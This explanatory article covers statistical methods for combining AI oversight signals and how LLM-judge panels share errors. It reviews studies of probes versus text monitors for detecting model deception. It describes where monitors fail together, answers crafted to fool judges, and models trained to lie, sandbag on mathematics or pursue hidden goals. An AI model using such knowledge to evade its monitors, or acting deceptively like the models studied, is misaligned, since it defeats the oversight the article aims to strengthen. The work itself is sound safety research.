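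Two circuit breakers failed together at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey on 25 February 1983. Opening either one would have cut the power that held up the control rods and let them drop into the reactor. Neither opened when the automatic signal arrived, and an operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. The same type of release mechanism had stuck in both breakers after poor maintenance. Each breaker also had a second release mechanism of a different design, but only the manual switch operated it. In Generic Letter 83-28, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told operators of similar plants to connect that second mechanism to the automatic signal as well.

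The beta-factor model is a convenient way for an overseer of AI systems to avoid multiplying small miss rates. If one monitor misses 5% of harmful actions and the overseer assumes a β of 10%, adding more monitors of the same kind can't reduce the joint miss rate below 0.5%. But the 10% comes from many years of records on pumps, valves and breakers. There is no comparable record for monitors, and some AI models, unlike valves, recognise tests and behave differently during them.

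The share also changes as components improve. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of harmful actions and a tenth of those misses have a common cause. If its developer eliminates nine tenths of the other misses, the monitor misses 0.19%, but more than half of the remaining misses have the common cause. An overseer who still used a β of 10% would expect two such monitors to both miss about 1 harmful action in 5,000, but they would actually both miss about 1 in 1,000.

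## Which ways of combining signals allow for correlation?

Nuclear engineers can use a beta factor because they have decades of failure records. The choice of method for merging several scores into one also depends on the available records. If someone has established whether each of many past cases was good or bad, a designer can measure how the signals vary together. Without such labels, the designer must infer the overlap from how often the signals agree, or use a rule that stays valid whatever the overlap is.

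### Training on labelled cases

Logistic regression, which Freeman and colleagues used to weight the terms of the LinkedIn score, fits all the weights together, so it can allow for correlation without measuring it separately. If the scores follow bell curves and have the same correlations among good cases as among bad ones, it finds the right weights given enough data. For the five monitors that each gave a ratio of 5, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, it would reduce the combined ratio from 3,125 to 15.

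*Cross-Sensor Periocular Biometrics for Partial Face Recognition in a Global Pandemic* (Alonso-Fernandez, Raja and colleagues, 2022) uses logistic regression to combine scores from nine programs that recognise people from the area around the eye. A designer can train one formula on all nine scores together, or convert each score separately into a log likelihood ratio and add the results. Adding is convenient when a score is missing, because the sum of the others is still a log likelihood ratio, but it is correct only if the programs err independently. Only the joint formula can give less weight to scores that repeat the same evidence.

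The merged system had up to 47% fewer false rejections than the best single program when matching infrared images to ordinary photographs, and 93% fewer when matching photographs from two different smartphones. It also outperformed a plain average of the scores and two machine-learning methods that were more flexible.

A weighted sum of signals isn't enough if their correlation differs between good and bad cases. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that the best rule for yes-or-no votes then needs extra terms for pairs of judges. In the paper's most extreme example, every judge votes yes half the time whatever the correct answer is, so a single vote carries no information. But when the correct answer is yes, the judges tend to vote together, whether for yes or for no. As the number of judges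 grows, a rule that uses only the size of the majority becomes almost perfect, while a rule that assumes independence does no better than guessing from the base rate.

A designer can add a term for each pair of signals to a logistic regression, but 5 signals form 10 pairs and 20 form 190, so the model quickly needs more labelled cases as signals are added.

### Copulas

Another approach is to model how often each combination of readings occurs among bad cases and among good ones, and take the ratio. A copula makes this easier by separating the signals' dependence from their individual distributions. The designer first describes each signal by itself, then converts its readings to percentiles and models only how the percentiles go together. For two readings *a* and *b*, the joint likelihood ratio becomes

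$$\frac{f(a\mid \text{bad})}{f(a\mid \text{good})}\times\frac{f(b\mid \text{bad})}{f(b\mid \text{good})}\times\frac{c_{\text{bad}}}{c_{\text{good}}}$$

Here *f* is the density of a reading, and *c* is how many times more common the pair of readings is than it would be if the readings were independent. The last factor corrects for correlation.

Suppose two monitors' scores have a correlation of 0.6 among harmless actions and are independent among harmful ones. An action scores at the 95th percentile of harmless actions on both monitors. Under the most common copula, the Gaussian, which gives the scores the same dependence as jointly normal variables, this pair of scores is about 3.4 times as common among harmless actions as it would be if the scores were independent. If each score has a likelihood ratio of 8, the pair's ratio is about 19 instead of the 64 obtained by multiplying the two ratios.

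The choice of copula matters most for extreme readings, where there is least data. With the bell-curve copula and a correlation of 0.6, when one score exceeds its 99.9th percentile, the other also exceeds its own about 9% of the time, and this share shrinks towards zero at higher percentiles. With a heavier-tailed copula (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom), the share levels off at about 37%. Among 10,000 harmless cases, only about ten exceed the 99.9th percentile on a given monitor, so the designer would have to judge whether the expected number of those ten that also exceed it on the other monitor is one or four.

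### Bayesian fusion with a correlation model

Trick and Rothkopf used simulations to show how multiplying correlated probabilities produces overconfidence, and they built a model that avoids it. The model learns from labelled cases what probabilities each classifier tends to give for each true outcome. In the model, each classifier's output has a random part of its own and a part shared by both classifiers, and the size of the shared part determines the correlation.

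If two classifiers both give probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% to three outcomes, multiplying them raises the first to 82%. That is correct if the classifiers are independent and well calibrated. As the correlation rises, the fused probability should fall towards 60%, reaching it at a correlation of 1.

Trick and Rothkopf tested the model on football odds from two bookmakers and on classifiers of DNA sequences. The two bookmakers' odds had a correlation of nearly 1, and fusing them added nothing, as expected. For DNA classifiers with correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, the model did better than either classifier alone and better than the fusion methods that assume independence.

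On all twelve data sets, it also had a lower log-loss, a measure that penalises confident mistakes, than an earlier correlation model. Its log-loss was 0.30 against 0.42 on one DNA set, and 1.06 against 1.17 on the bookmaker data. Giving every outcome a probability of one third would score 1.10 on the bookmaker data, so neither result there was impressive. Each real-data figure comes from only five random test sets of 60 cases, and some of the differences are well within the variation between test sets.

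Modelling each classifier can also correct its habitual bias or underconfidence. One highly correlated pair of DNA classifiers improved for this reason, although fusion itself added nothing.

### Inferring error rates from agreement

An overseer of AI systems may have thousands of verdicts and almost no confirmed answers. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a method for this situation. It starts with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority vote, and estimates each judge's error rates by comparing the judge's votes with those answers. It then gives the more accurate judges more weight, revises the answers and repeats until the answers stop changing much. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips labelled for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, used the method to choose labels when annotators disagreed.

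Agreement can reveal accuracy because independent judges have only one reason to agree more often than chance, which is that they are often right. Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes, and each judge is equally accurate on both kinds. If *g*₁₂ is how often judges 1 and 2 agree, the accuracy *a*₁ of judge 1 follows from

$$(2a_1-1)^2=\frac{(2g_{12}-1)(2g_{13}-1)}{2g_{23}-1}$$

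Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. Without anyone checking the answers, the formula gives an accuracy of 90% for judge 1, 80% for judge 2, and 70% for judge 3.

The calculation assumes conditional independence, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the method's key assumption. Suppose judge 1 is still right 90% of the time, but judges 2 and 3 are copies and are right 70% of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with judge 1 on 66% of questions. The formula then estimates that the copies are 100% accurate and judge 1 is 66% accurate. More data wouldn't help, because this wrong answer fits the votes perfectly. The judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* shared enough mistakes to raise the same concern, though they weren't copies.

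Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found this failure in practice. They used the Dawid-Skene method to estimate the maximum rate at which two language models could both accept a false claim. On claims about film reviews, the measured rate exceeded this estimated maximum in 51 to 53 of 78 model pairs, depending on how the researchers read the models' verdicts. The estimate failed less often on other data sets, and never on some of them.

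### Repeated checks under a shared bias

A system that asks for one opinion after another can also wrongly treat those opinions as independent. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study how humans and AI models check labels. They prove that if a shared bias persists from check to check, updating as if the checks were independent can lead to unlimited confidence in a wrong label.

For example, suppose 70% of labels are correct, 20% are wrong in an ordinary way, and 10% are wrong in a way that appeals to a bias all the reviewers share. Correct labels pass each check 90% of the time, ordinary wrong ones 20%, and appealing wrong ones 90%. After ten passes, a system that treats the checks as independent calculates a 99.97% probability that the label is correct. The true probability is 87.5%, because the passes rule out ordinary mistakes but cannot distinguish a correct label from an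 appealing wrong one.

Yang and colleagues therefore track the probability of each combination of label and bias. When further checks would be uninformative, their system can ask for a fresh label or refer the case for a final decision. Where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, tracking the label and bias jointly reduced the expected loss by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking them separately. This modest gain depends on knowing how the bias affects each kind of check.

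### Modelling the shared errors without labels

If judges' errors overlap, combining their votes correctly requires more than each judge's error rates. Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example with three judges, two of which have similar training data and prompts. For one pattern of votes, the probability that the answer is yes is 3.8%, but a calculation that assumes independence gives 96.8%, even with the correct error rates for each judge. That pattern occurs in only about 1 case in 400, so the example doesn't show how large the error usually is.

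Balasubramanian and colleagues account for correlation with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It gives each pair of judges a number for how strongly they tend to vote alike, and in its most flexible form this number depends on the correct answer. They fitted the model to the votes of six language models without using any correct answers. Compared with a weighted vote that assumes independence, accuracy rose from 82% to 90% at judging whether a passage answers a question, from 72% to 79% at recognising toxic comments, and from 61% to 68% at checking summaries. The most flexible form requires 42 numbers besides the base rate for six judges and 420 for twenty, so fitting it takes many cases, even though their correct answers can be unknown.

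*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that a few hidden factors influence many judges at once. One is the true quality of the answer, and the others are distractions such as its length. CARE first separates links between particular judges from variation shared by the whole panel. It then splits the shared variation into factors, takes the strongest one as quality, and weights the judges by how closely they follow it. A second version, CARE-Tensor, sorts the judges into three groups that seem independent after accounting for the hidden factors, and uses patterns across the groups to tell quality from distraction.

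Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with panels of 11 to 20 small language models. The table gives the accuracy on six tasks with two possible answers.

| Task | Majority vote | Plain average | Dawid-Skene | CARE-SVD (strongest factor) | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-Arena (preferred reply) | 52% | 55% | 55% | 58% | 56% |
| CivilComments (toxic or not) | 69% | 69% | 74% | 78% | 75% |
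| PKU-BETTER (better answer) | 70% | 73% | 55% | 69% | 78% |
| PKU-SAFER (safer answer) | 70% | 72% | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| SHP (preferred reply) | 63% | 63% | 61% | 54% | 70% |
| Summarize (better summary) | 60% | 68% | 71% | 70% | 81% |

CARE-Tensor beat the plain average on every task, by 1 to 13 percentage points. CARE-SVD did worse than the plain average on three tasks, and Dawid-Skene did little better than a coin flip on three. Someone without labels wouldn't know which of these results they were getting.

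On six other tasks, where the judges gave numerical ratings, CARE-SVD always had the smallest error. The largest improvement Zhao and colleagues report is 26.8% over majority vote, on one of those tasks. The improvement over a plain average on the same task is about 9%.

CARE also gave some protection against answers written to fool the judges. An answer consisting only of "Thought process:" fooled a majority of the judges 67% of the time but never fooled CARE-Tensor. The single word "Solution" fooled a majority 56% of the time and CARE-Tensor 37% of the time.

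The assumption that quality is the strongest shared factor is reasonable when good and bad answers are both common, but it would probably fail for monitors that look for rare harm. Suppose harm raises every monitor's score by three standard deviations. If half the actions are harmful, this adds 9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.25 to each score's variance, which is more than all other sources of variation combined. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, it adds only 0.0009. A shared sensitivity to security vocabulary that gives the monitors a correlation of 0.3 would then account for over 300 times as much variance as harm does, and CARE would measure vocabulary instead of harm.

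Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated cases to identify the right factor when the usual assumption is doubtful. Some outside information seems unavoidable. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that, without an outside reference or further assumptions, judges' scores and disagreements cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) estimates such errors by assuming a single common factor, but describes that assumption as untestable.

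### Combining evidence when the dependence is unknown

A designer can also choose a rule that limits false alarms whatever the correlation is, instead of estimating it. One such rule uses e-values, which are measures of evidence that are never negative and have an expected value of at most 1 when nothing is wrong. Vovk and Wang (2020), in *E-values*, interpret an e-value as the result of a bet against the claim that nothing is wrong. The bet starts with 1 unit of money and gains nothing on average if the claim is true, so a large payout is evidence against the claim.

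Likelihood ratios are e-values. The monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate gives a ratio of 90 when it flags an action and about 0.1 when it doesn't. The average ratio among harmless actions is 0.01 × 90 + 0.99 × 0.1, or 1. An e-value with that average can reach 20 for at most one harmless action in 20, so an alarm threshold of 20 guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

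The average of several e-values is also an e-value, no matter how the signals depend on one another, because the expected value of an average is always the average of the expected values. Vovk and Wang prove that if nothing is known about the dependence, no other rule that treats all the signals alike can extract more evidence.

The product of e-values is an e-value if the signals are independent, or if they arrive in sequence and each signal's e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given all the earlier readings. Likelihood ratios that count only what each new reading adds, like those of Ebihara and colleagues for video, meet the second condition.

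If five signals give e-values of 20, 20, 1, 1 and 1, their average is 8.6 and their product is 400. At a threshold of 20, only the product raises an alarm. The product is valid if the signals are independent, but it can raise far too many false alarms if they aren't. Suppose each signal gives an e-value of 2 for half of harmless actions and 0 for the rest. If the five signals are copies of one another, their product is 32 for half of harmless actions, so the false-alarm rate is 50% instead of the 5% that a threshold of 20 is meant to guarantee.

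Similar rules exist for p-values. A p-value is the probability that a harmless case would look at least this suspicious, so small values are evidence of harm. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest of five p-values by five, which gives a valid p-value however the five depend on each other. Doubling their average also gives a valid p-value. The doubling is needed because p-values can offset each other. Suppose one p-value is below 0.10 in 10% of harmless cases, and in those cases a second equals 0.10 minus the first. Their average is then exactly 0.05 in 10% of harmless cases, but a valid p-value would be 0.05 or lower in at most 5% of them.

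Fisher's method, which is based on the product of the p-values, requires them to be independent. For five p-values of 0.04, it gives a combined value of 0.0004, while doubling the average gives 0.08 and the Bonferroni correction gives 0.20, so only Fisher's method raises an alarm at a 5% limit.

Rules that protect against unknown dependence can miss many harmful actions. The table applies four rules to five equally good monitors whose scores follow bell curves. Each monitor alone detects 26% of harmful actions at a 5% false-alarm rate, and each rule is meant to keep the combined false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

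| Rule | Harmful actions caught if the monitors are independent | False alarms if they are copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores, with the threshold for independent monitors | 72% | 23% |
| Product of likelihood ratios, threshold 20 | 41% | 14% |
| Five times the smallest p-value | 38% | 1% |
| Average of likelihood ratios, threshold 20 | under 0.1% | 0.02% |

The last rule does so badly because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. If every monitor gives a ratio of 5, the average will never reach a threshold of 20, however many monitors there are. Averaging therefore loses the main benefit of combining signals, which is that weak evidence adds up.

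A different choice of e-values greatly reduces this loss. Suppose each monitor's e-value is 100 if its score is as high as the top 1% of its scores for harmless actions, and 0 otherwise. With five monitors, a single score that high brings the average to 20, and the rule detects 38% of harmful actions, the same as the Bonferroni correction. Ramdas and Wang (2025) state in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that any method for combining dependent evidence that is not based on e-values can be improved on.

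These guarantees require good knowledge of harmless cases, but they don't require examples of confirmed attacks. A wrong guess about what attacks look like makes the rule miss more of them without raising the false-alarm limit. The limit fails if harmless behaviour changes, as card spending did in 2020. The limit is also hard to make strict enough when harm is rare. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would require a threshold of 100,000, so the e-values from five signals would have to add up to 500,000.

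### When a plain average does better

A trained combination relies most on the signals that worked best in training, so it is vulnerable if one of them stops working. Suppose two independent monitors have strengths of 3 and 1, again measured as the gap between harmful and harmless actions in standard deviations. Training gives the stronger monitor three times the weight of the weaker one. The agent then starts a new kind of task on which the stronger monitor is useless. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detection rates are as follows.

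| Combination | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 94% | 9% |
| Plain average | 88% | 17% |

The plain average's catch rate is 6 percentage points lower in familiar conditions but nearly twice as high in the new ones. It would lose this advantage if the weaker monitor failed instead, so its merit is that it depends less on any one signal. It also has no weights to estimate, which helps when there are few labelled cases.

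Gorbett and colleagues measured a similar reversal. They trained a detector to find false claims among those that two models' probes had both accepted. Its average AUROC was 0.82 within a single data set but fell to 0.64 when they trained it on four data sets and tested it on a fifth. In 67 of 428 such tests, it ranked claims worse than chance. A simple score based on how close the less certain probe was to rejecting the claim needed no further training and reached 0.71. The comparison somewhat favours the simple score, because the researchers retrained the probes as well as the detector for the tests on new data.

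A designer who expects conditions to vary can include measurements of those conditions when combining signals. *Benchmarking Quality-Dependent and Cost-Sensitive Score-Level Multimodal Biometric Fusion Algorithms* (Poh, Bourlai and colleagues, 2009) compared 22 systems from seven teams for merging face, fingerprint and iris scores. When the cameras and sensors changed, the systems that used automatic measurements of image quality performed best. Such measurements help only with the changes they capture.

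The table compares the main methods by what they require and how they tend to fail.

| Method | Labels needed | Dependence assumed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | None for the weights; harmless cases for the threshold | None for the weights | Gives poor signals as much weight as good ones |
| Logistic regression | Many good and bad cases | The same among good and bad cases, unless the designer adds terms for pairs | Weights no longer fit after conditions change |
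| Copula | Many good and bad cases, including extreme ones | The form of the chosen copula | Misjudges how often extreme readings coincide |
| Bayesian correlation model | Enough good and bad cases to model each classifier | Positive correlation of a particular form | Misjudges the overlap if the real correlation has another form |
| Dawid-Skene | None | Conditional independence | Trusts judges that make the same mistakes |
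| Ising model | None, but many unlabelled cases | Stable links between pairs of judges | Too many numbers to estimate for a large panel |
| CARE | None, or a small human-rated set | A few hidden factors, with quality the strongest | Mistakes a shared bias for quality |
| Product of e-values | Harmless cases | Independence, or a valid sequence | Too many false alarms when signals overlap |
| Average of e-values, or Bonferroni correction | Harmless cases | None | Misses harm that leaves only weak traces in many signals |

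## How independent are the signals available about an AI system?

How to combine signals depends on how much they overlap. For AI systems, most measurements of overlap come from language models answering questions with known answers, because researchers can check which models got which questions wrong. A monitor built on a language model does a similar job when it judges an action, so these results are a reasonable first guide. They may understate the overlap, though, because most of the questions weren't written to fool the models.

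### Panels of language models

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Each model judged 1,000 items from each of three collections of short texts. For MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority's answer counted as correct.

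The study compared the panel's majority vote with that of nine simulated judges whose votes on each item were independent. Each simulated judge had the same error rate as a real one at each level of human disagreement (low, medium or high). The table also includes RewardBench, where the judges chose the better of two chatbot replies.

| Items | Effective number of judges | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent judges |
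|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the three collections of short texts, the panel scored 8 to 22 percentage points below a panel of independent judges. It beat its best member only on MNLI, by just 0.2 points. On MNLI it also beat the average judge, which was right about 68% of the time. Beating the average judge is some help to an overseer who has no correct answers and so can't tell which judge is best.

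Unanimous votes were much weaker evidence than they seemed. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and 9% of those answers were wrong. If the judges were independent, only about 0.02% would be wrong.

The effective number rose only to 2.67 on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed. The low number therefore isn't due only to ambiguous items, where a model that disagrees with the majority of people may not be wrong. The judges also shared a bias toward finding contradictions. On about half of the items that all nine got wrong, they marked a contradiction where most people saw none.

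Panels of ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. This comparison favours people, because the correct answer was whatever most of them chose, so a mistake that most of them made would have counted as correct.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each company reduced the effective number of judges to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

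Rewording the prompt or adding randomness to the answers made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike, and the panel's accuracy on MNLI fell from 72% to 69%.

More sophisticated ways of combining the judges' votes didn't help much either. The Dawid-Skene method did worse than a plain majority on MNLI and closed 10.5% of the gap on AlphaNLI, the best result from any stable method. Weighting judges by their correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI.

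The paper concludes that no weighting scheme could overcome the overlap. Its tests don't support a conclusion that broad, because they did not include methods that model the shared errors, such as CARE-Tensor.

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) found a similar amount of overlap but a more useful panel in *SynthAVE*. They paired each of seven models with three prompts to make 21 judges, which checked whether 12,726 product listings supported claims such as "the colour is silver". The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but no single judge did better than the panel. Varying the model helped more than varying the prompt. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

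The panel had an advantage in this test, however, because the "correct" answers came partly from the panel itself. When its vote matched the label that the data-generating program had assigned, as it did for 89% of listings, the researchers accepted that label without review. An expert who checked 400 of the accepted labels overturned 12, but none of the 100 on which all the judges had agreed. Unanimity was probably more reliable here than on MNLI because the questions were clearer and the vote also had to match a label from outside the panel.

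### More accurate models make more similar mistakes

These panels are small, so their results could depend on which models the researchers chose. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and one with 71. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer to the questions they both got wrong.

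On the larger leaderboard, the average pair of models gave the same wrong answer on 42% of the questions that both missed, compared with 13% if models picked among the wrong answers at random. On the smaller one, the figures were 60% and 33%. For one pair, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, the rate was 99.9%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

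After adjusting for other factors, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. The fitted effects also imply that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on wrong answers more often than two average models do, by 5 points on the larger leaderboard and 13 on the smaller. Replacing two mediocre monitors with two excellent ones from different companies may therefore reduce the number of mistakes but increase the share that both monitors make.

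Part of the agreement may occur because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The measure also doesn't apply directly to monitors that answer yes or no. Such a monitor can be wrong about an action in only one way, so two mistaken monitors always agree. The relevant measure for them is how often both are wrong about the same action.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a measure of exactly that. It compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

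$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

If two models are each right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% by chance. κ divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the models instead agree on 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions. Goel and colleagues refined κ to use the probability a model gives each answer and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

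One study divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Hard questions explained little of the increase, because models were only slightly more similar on them.

The similarity also affects how models grade one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers without access to the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% against 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

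Kim and colleagues explain that a judge model marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer, so it overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. This links two signals that look separate to an overseer. If one model grades a safety evaluation and a closely related model monitors the system after release, both may accept the same harmful answer.

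Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole panel fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A Gaussian copula fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted only 2.3%, and one with heavier tails predicted 2.6%. Choosing among these models' answers, by voting or any other method, could therefore have given the right answer on at most 94.8% of the problems.

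With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and a few errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern. But Chen found a similar excess on coding tasks, where running the program shows whether it works. An overseer who has measured only pairwise correlations should probably expect a large set of monitors to fail together more often than those correlations imply.

### Low agreement can be a sign of weak monitors

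Good monitors have to agree fairly often, because they detect the same harmful actions. Choosing the monitors that agree least can therefore favor bad ones. For example, two monitors that flag actions at random are perfectly independent but useless.

A vote may not help even when the judges' errors are independent. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. A majority vote is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker judges often outvote the best one. The ideal weighted vote would avoid this loss, but only by always following the best judge.

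Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested every possible group of three models from pools of 20 to 30. In every group, at least one of the other two models correctly answered a question that the strongest model got wrong. Yet a majority vote beat the strongest model in only 10% of groups on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, 5% on a test of common misconceptions, and under 1% on questions that required combining facts from several documents.

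A sensible designer would not choose most of these groups, since many combined a strong model with two much weaker ones. The comparison also assumes that the designer knows which member is strongest. Still, it shows that a simple vote can use little of the available variety.

The same study explains why a diversity score can be misleading. One such score is the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong. Two independent models score 19% if each is 90% accurate and 64% if each is 60% accurate, so the weaker pair looks far more diverse. Across the three tests, the correlation between the score and the models' average error rate was at least 0.97, so someone who selected models by this score would mostly select inaccurate ones.

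In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) found that better AI monitors agreed with each other more, and that weak ones disagreed largely because they made different mistakes. On new data, the best single monitor beat the panels selected for skill and diversity.

Chen found that when models were equally good, a group with less correlated errors did better than repeated answers from one model. A designer should therefore check that a second monitor is good enough before considering how different it is from the first. The decision to add it should depend on how many harmful actions it catches that the first one misses, at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

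### Do probes add evidence that the text lacks?

If language models that read the same text share so many mistakes, a probe might be a better second signal because it reads the model's activations, which may contain information the model never writes down. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's Deception Team, 2026) argues that text monitoring has structural limits and that methods using a model's internal representations are more promising. If a model keeps a goal out of everything it writes, a text monitor can't detect that goal, but a probe might.

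A model computes its activations from the text, so a probe can do well by responding to the same words that a text monitor reads. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of probes for malicious requests fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, far worse than chance, when the researchers removed the most telling words. The probes then usually scored harmless requests above malicious ones, so they would mislead anyone who combined them with other signals.

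A prompt's layout can also distort probe results. Some researchers have used probes to argue that models internally represent whether they are being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that such probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmark questions and failed on free-form prompts. They would probably miss a realistic test written as an ordinary conversation.

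These experiments show that some probes learned superficial cues, but the activations may also contain subtler information that those probes didn't use. A probe learns whatever best separates its training examples. If every malicious example contains words such as "exploit" and no harmless one does, the probe can separate the two groups by those words alone.

### The record against text monitors

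Early comparisons found probes about as good as text monitors. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* describes a test in which the best deception probes roughly matched GPT-4o reading the transcript, although the researchers had put more work into improving the probes. The probes sometimes wrongly flagged a model's honest confession of an earlier deception. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that probes matched medium-sized text monitors while using a small fraction of the compute, but leaves open whether any dangerous states can be detected only from activations.

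In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reported that their probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-alarm rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated this work at AISI and found an error in how the published code set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the detection rate to 73%.

Cooney and colleagues then compared models instructed to lie with models they had trained to lie. One of the trained models, for example, deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English and denied it when asked. The table gives median results for three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest replies the detector doesn't flag, so 50% is no better than chance.

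| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, instructed to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe in the style of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 85% | 52% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe that reads the answer to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier that uses answers to unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 0.93 | 0.62 |

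The two probes kept more of their ability to rank replies than their balanced accuracy suggests. Balanced accuracy fell partly because the researchers had set the threshold on ordinary chat, and it no longer suited the new models.

A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 82%. But this monitor had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues kept only the cases in which the reasoning clearly revealed the hidden belief. They needed some evidence that the model was really lying, and any such evidence favours monitors that can read it.

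The strongest results for probes come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They trained several kinds of probe on about 163,000 conversations, half of which contained a statement that contradicted a well-known fact or something earlier in the conversation. They then tested the probes on agents that carried out a hidden task alongside an ordinary one. After each step, a program added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

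The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of scenarios and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors. The probes' advantage was small by this measure but much larger at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate, on the agent with the largest gap, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the hidden task began than the main text monitor did.

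The text monitors in this test could read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. Some of the strongest commercial models also did badly as monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests. The results therefore don't show that a probe would beat the best text monitor with full access.

The clearest evidence that activations contain information missing from the text comes from another experiment in the same study. Two models denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one of them had learned it in training. With the reasoning removed, a monitor could not tell from the text which model was lying, but a probe on the activations separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

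Hollinsworth and colleagues ran similar tests on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from the AISI study. The AUROC was at least 0.90 for five models, just over 0.80 for two and 0.63 for the one that did badly on mathematics. These results are better than AISI's, probably because the probes were trained on more varied data and could combine information from many layers of the model.

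A much simpler method is to ask the model whether it answered truthfully and compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". This worked about as well as the main probe, with a median AUROC of 0.91 for both. The information is therefore missing from the written answer but can be extracted without a probe. The two methods may fail on the same lies, since both depend on the model internally distinguishing true statements from false ones.

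This test, like AISI's, included only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's reasoning. It is therefore weak evidence about lies that leave no trace in the reasoning, which are the lies an overseer would most need a probe to detect.

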